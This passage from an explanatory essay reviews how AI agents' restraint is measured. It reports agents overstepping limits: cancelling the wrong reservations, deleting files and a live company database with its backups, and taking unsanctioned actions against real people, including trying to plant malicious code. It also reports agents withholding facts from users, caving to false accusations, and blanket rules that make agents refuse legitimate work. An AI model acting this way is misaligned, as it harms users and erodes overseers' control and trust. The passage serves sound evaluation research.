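If an agent's true rate of destructive acts is 1 per cent, it has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of committing none in 300 independent runs. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. In one test in *The Memory Trap*, the agent acted unsafely in none of 10 runs when it had no saved note, but a true rate of 26 per cent would produce that result one time in twenty.

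Comparing two versions of a task also takes many runs. If an agent destroys the marsh in 10 per cent of runs of one version and 5 per cent of runs of the other, a tester needs about 435 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Thirty repeats of each of ten tasks give 300 runs, but a tester may learn little from them about an eleventh task.

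### Agents that see one record when there are two

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They tested agents built on large language models, which are trained on text and can also operate software tools. In one set of 16 tasks, a user asks for an irreversible change to a named record, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Sometimes two reservations fit the name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search tool showed. They ran each agent 80 times per condition and reported the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) separately from 36 earlier ones.

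| What the search shows | Earlier agents that act | Newest models that act |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, the agents did not know about the other reservation, and nearly all of them acted. In the third, they were told that their list might be incomplete. The earlier agents ignored this, although most of them said, when asked separately, that more reservations might exist. The newest models usually held back after being told, even when there was really only one reservation, but they did not allow for gaps that nobody had mentioned.

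Some of the results look more like information-seeking than obedience. When the search reported a count of two, the newest models always opened the second reservation before deciding. When Zhao and colleagues had an older model, gpt-oss-120b, reason more before acting, it opened the second record more than 90 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent. It then acted in under 5 per cent of runs when two records matched but in nearly all runs when only one did, whereas a blanket rule against acting would have reduced both figures.

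The researchers also tried such a rule, instructing agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search showed the count, the rule cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54 to 9 per cent. But it also made most of them at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when only one record existed and they should have gone ahead. When the search gave no sign of the second record, agents with the rule acted about as often with two records as with one, so the rule did not help them recognise the dangerous case.

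Finally, 13 of the earlier agents, but none of the newest models, did the task with a tool for undoing the change. Those that had previously held back acted more often. Both caution from limited foresight and a rule against irreversible acts predict this, and the experiment did not combine reversibility with the other changes that would distinguish them. Of the 12 agents that acted under the count, 11 told the user about the second reservation in at most half of the cases where they acted, so the user often had no reason to undo anything.

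In all these tasks the user bears the loss. An agent that cancels the wrong flight loses nothing it will need later. So, unlike the paperclip agent, an agent that holds back in these tasks can't be doing so to keep its own options open.

### Benchmarks of restraint

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments for *AgentAbstain*. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent.

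Some agents took the irreversible step and then said they would not proceed. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat and left the traveller without a flight. This is short lookahead, because the agents could have checked for seats before cancelling.

Liu and colleagues found that restraint was largely independent of general ability at the tasks, which is some evidence against the idea that more competent models are automatically more cautious. But they ran each task only once per model, and about half the tasks asked for a report rather than a change to the environment. They also tested older models than the ones that did best in the reservation experiment.

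Other benchmarks measure whether an agent acts without permission, which is different from acting irreversibly. If the paperclip agent fences off the marsh without asking, anyone can take the fence down, but nobody can undo the result if it clears the marsh on its owners' orders. An act can also be both unauthorized and irreversible. A test that counts only unauthorized acts, or only irreversible ones, will miss some of the harm.

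*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents do more than the user asked. In one harmless request to tidy a folder, the agents should have deleted two junk files and left the rest. Three of the four agents also deleted an old file of login details. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, summarises about 7,500 runs of this benchmark. When the testers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The review suggests that the agent was matching its behaviour to that sentence instead of inferring the limits from the task. The rule explanation predicts this result, although a reasoning agent could also do somewhat worse after losing useful information.

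*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks, over 10,000 runs that combined four coding agents with five models. Its method adapts the scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often agents act this way in ordinary work.

### OpenAI's tests of data-destroying actions

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex (2025) has a separate section on actions that destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that even a simple request such as "clean the folder" can involve a dangerous operation, and that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt one when they found changes the user had made during the task.

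To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. On a new test of whether models preserve users' changes, scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for later models. The testers planted data in the working environment, and the model had to complete a difficult task without overwriting that data.

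| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol left the data intact in 83 per cent of runs, but it both preserved the data and finished the task correctly in only 44 per cent. In another 39 per cent, the data survived but the task failed. Some of those cases may be luck, since an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to overwrite anything. OpenAI previously relied on extra instructions urging caution and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, which may partly explain the lower avoidance score.

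OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest results. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and always left a safe way to finish the task. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
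|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The three older models took destructive actions only without the policy, so at least some of their restraint comes from an instruction. Astra took none even without the policy, but it had also been trained to take care over consequential actions, and OpenAI did not vary whether it could undo its actions. OpenAI warns that passing a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

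Results also depend heavily on the test. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for asking before making financial transactions. In September's deliberately confusing office tasks, it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4 per cent of runs with the policy and 38 per cent without it.

Tests like these can show how often a trained system destroys things in a given setting, and whether an instruction, a warning or an undo button changes that, but they can't settle whether an ideal reasoner would hold back. PonPonPon had said that carefulness learned by systems in toy environments is little evidence of what an agent would work out unprompted. The same applies to a model that OpenAI rewarded for leaving edits alone. Bad results don't refute the argument either. An agent that cancels a flight before looking for another has failed to think ahead, whereas the argument is about an agent that knows how little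 it can foresee.

An ideal reasoner's goal, its beliefs and how heavily it discounts the future determine what it would do. Nobody can yet measure these in a language model, and most of the tests don't give the agent a long-term goal for which the destroyed data might later be useful.

### Documented cases

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said that the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody had asked for it, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms lost reservations and could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting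 autonomously*, the newest usable backup was months old, and the company could not fully recover the data added since.

The agent acted without permission, and what it did was irreversible. Its instructions forbade destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule's wording doesn't cover databases, though deleting one plainly goes against its purpose. When Crane's team questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. That reply can't establish the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. If the reply is right, though, the agent had no reason to hold back, since it believed the deletion was harmless.

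Other cases seem to involve a mistake about what the action would affect. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security site that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no protective barrier, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another agent that deleted files after mishandling links between folders. These reports show that such losses happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which an agent deleted nothing important.

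A software barrier can work even when the agent doesn't recognise the danger. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of an error. In tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the experimenters blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence that the work was wrong or a user confirmed a second time. This cut needless corrections by about 72 per cent, even though the agents still often accepted the false accusation. A tester who wants to measure the agent's own caution has to switch such barriers off, preferably where the agent can't destroy anything real.

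In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a test connected to the live internet had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Agents took such action in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world.

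This was a case of acting without permission more than of acting irreversibly. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left on the site, though nobody can undo an attempt to deceive a real person. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it is not sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The 10 runs out of 122 don't give a reliable rate, even for these conditions, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.
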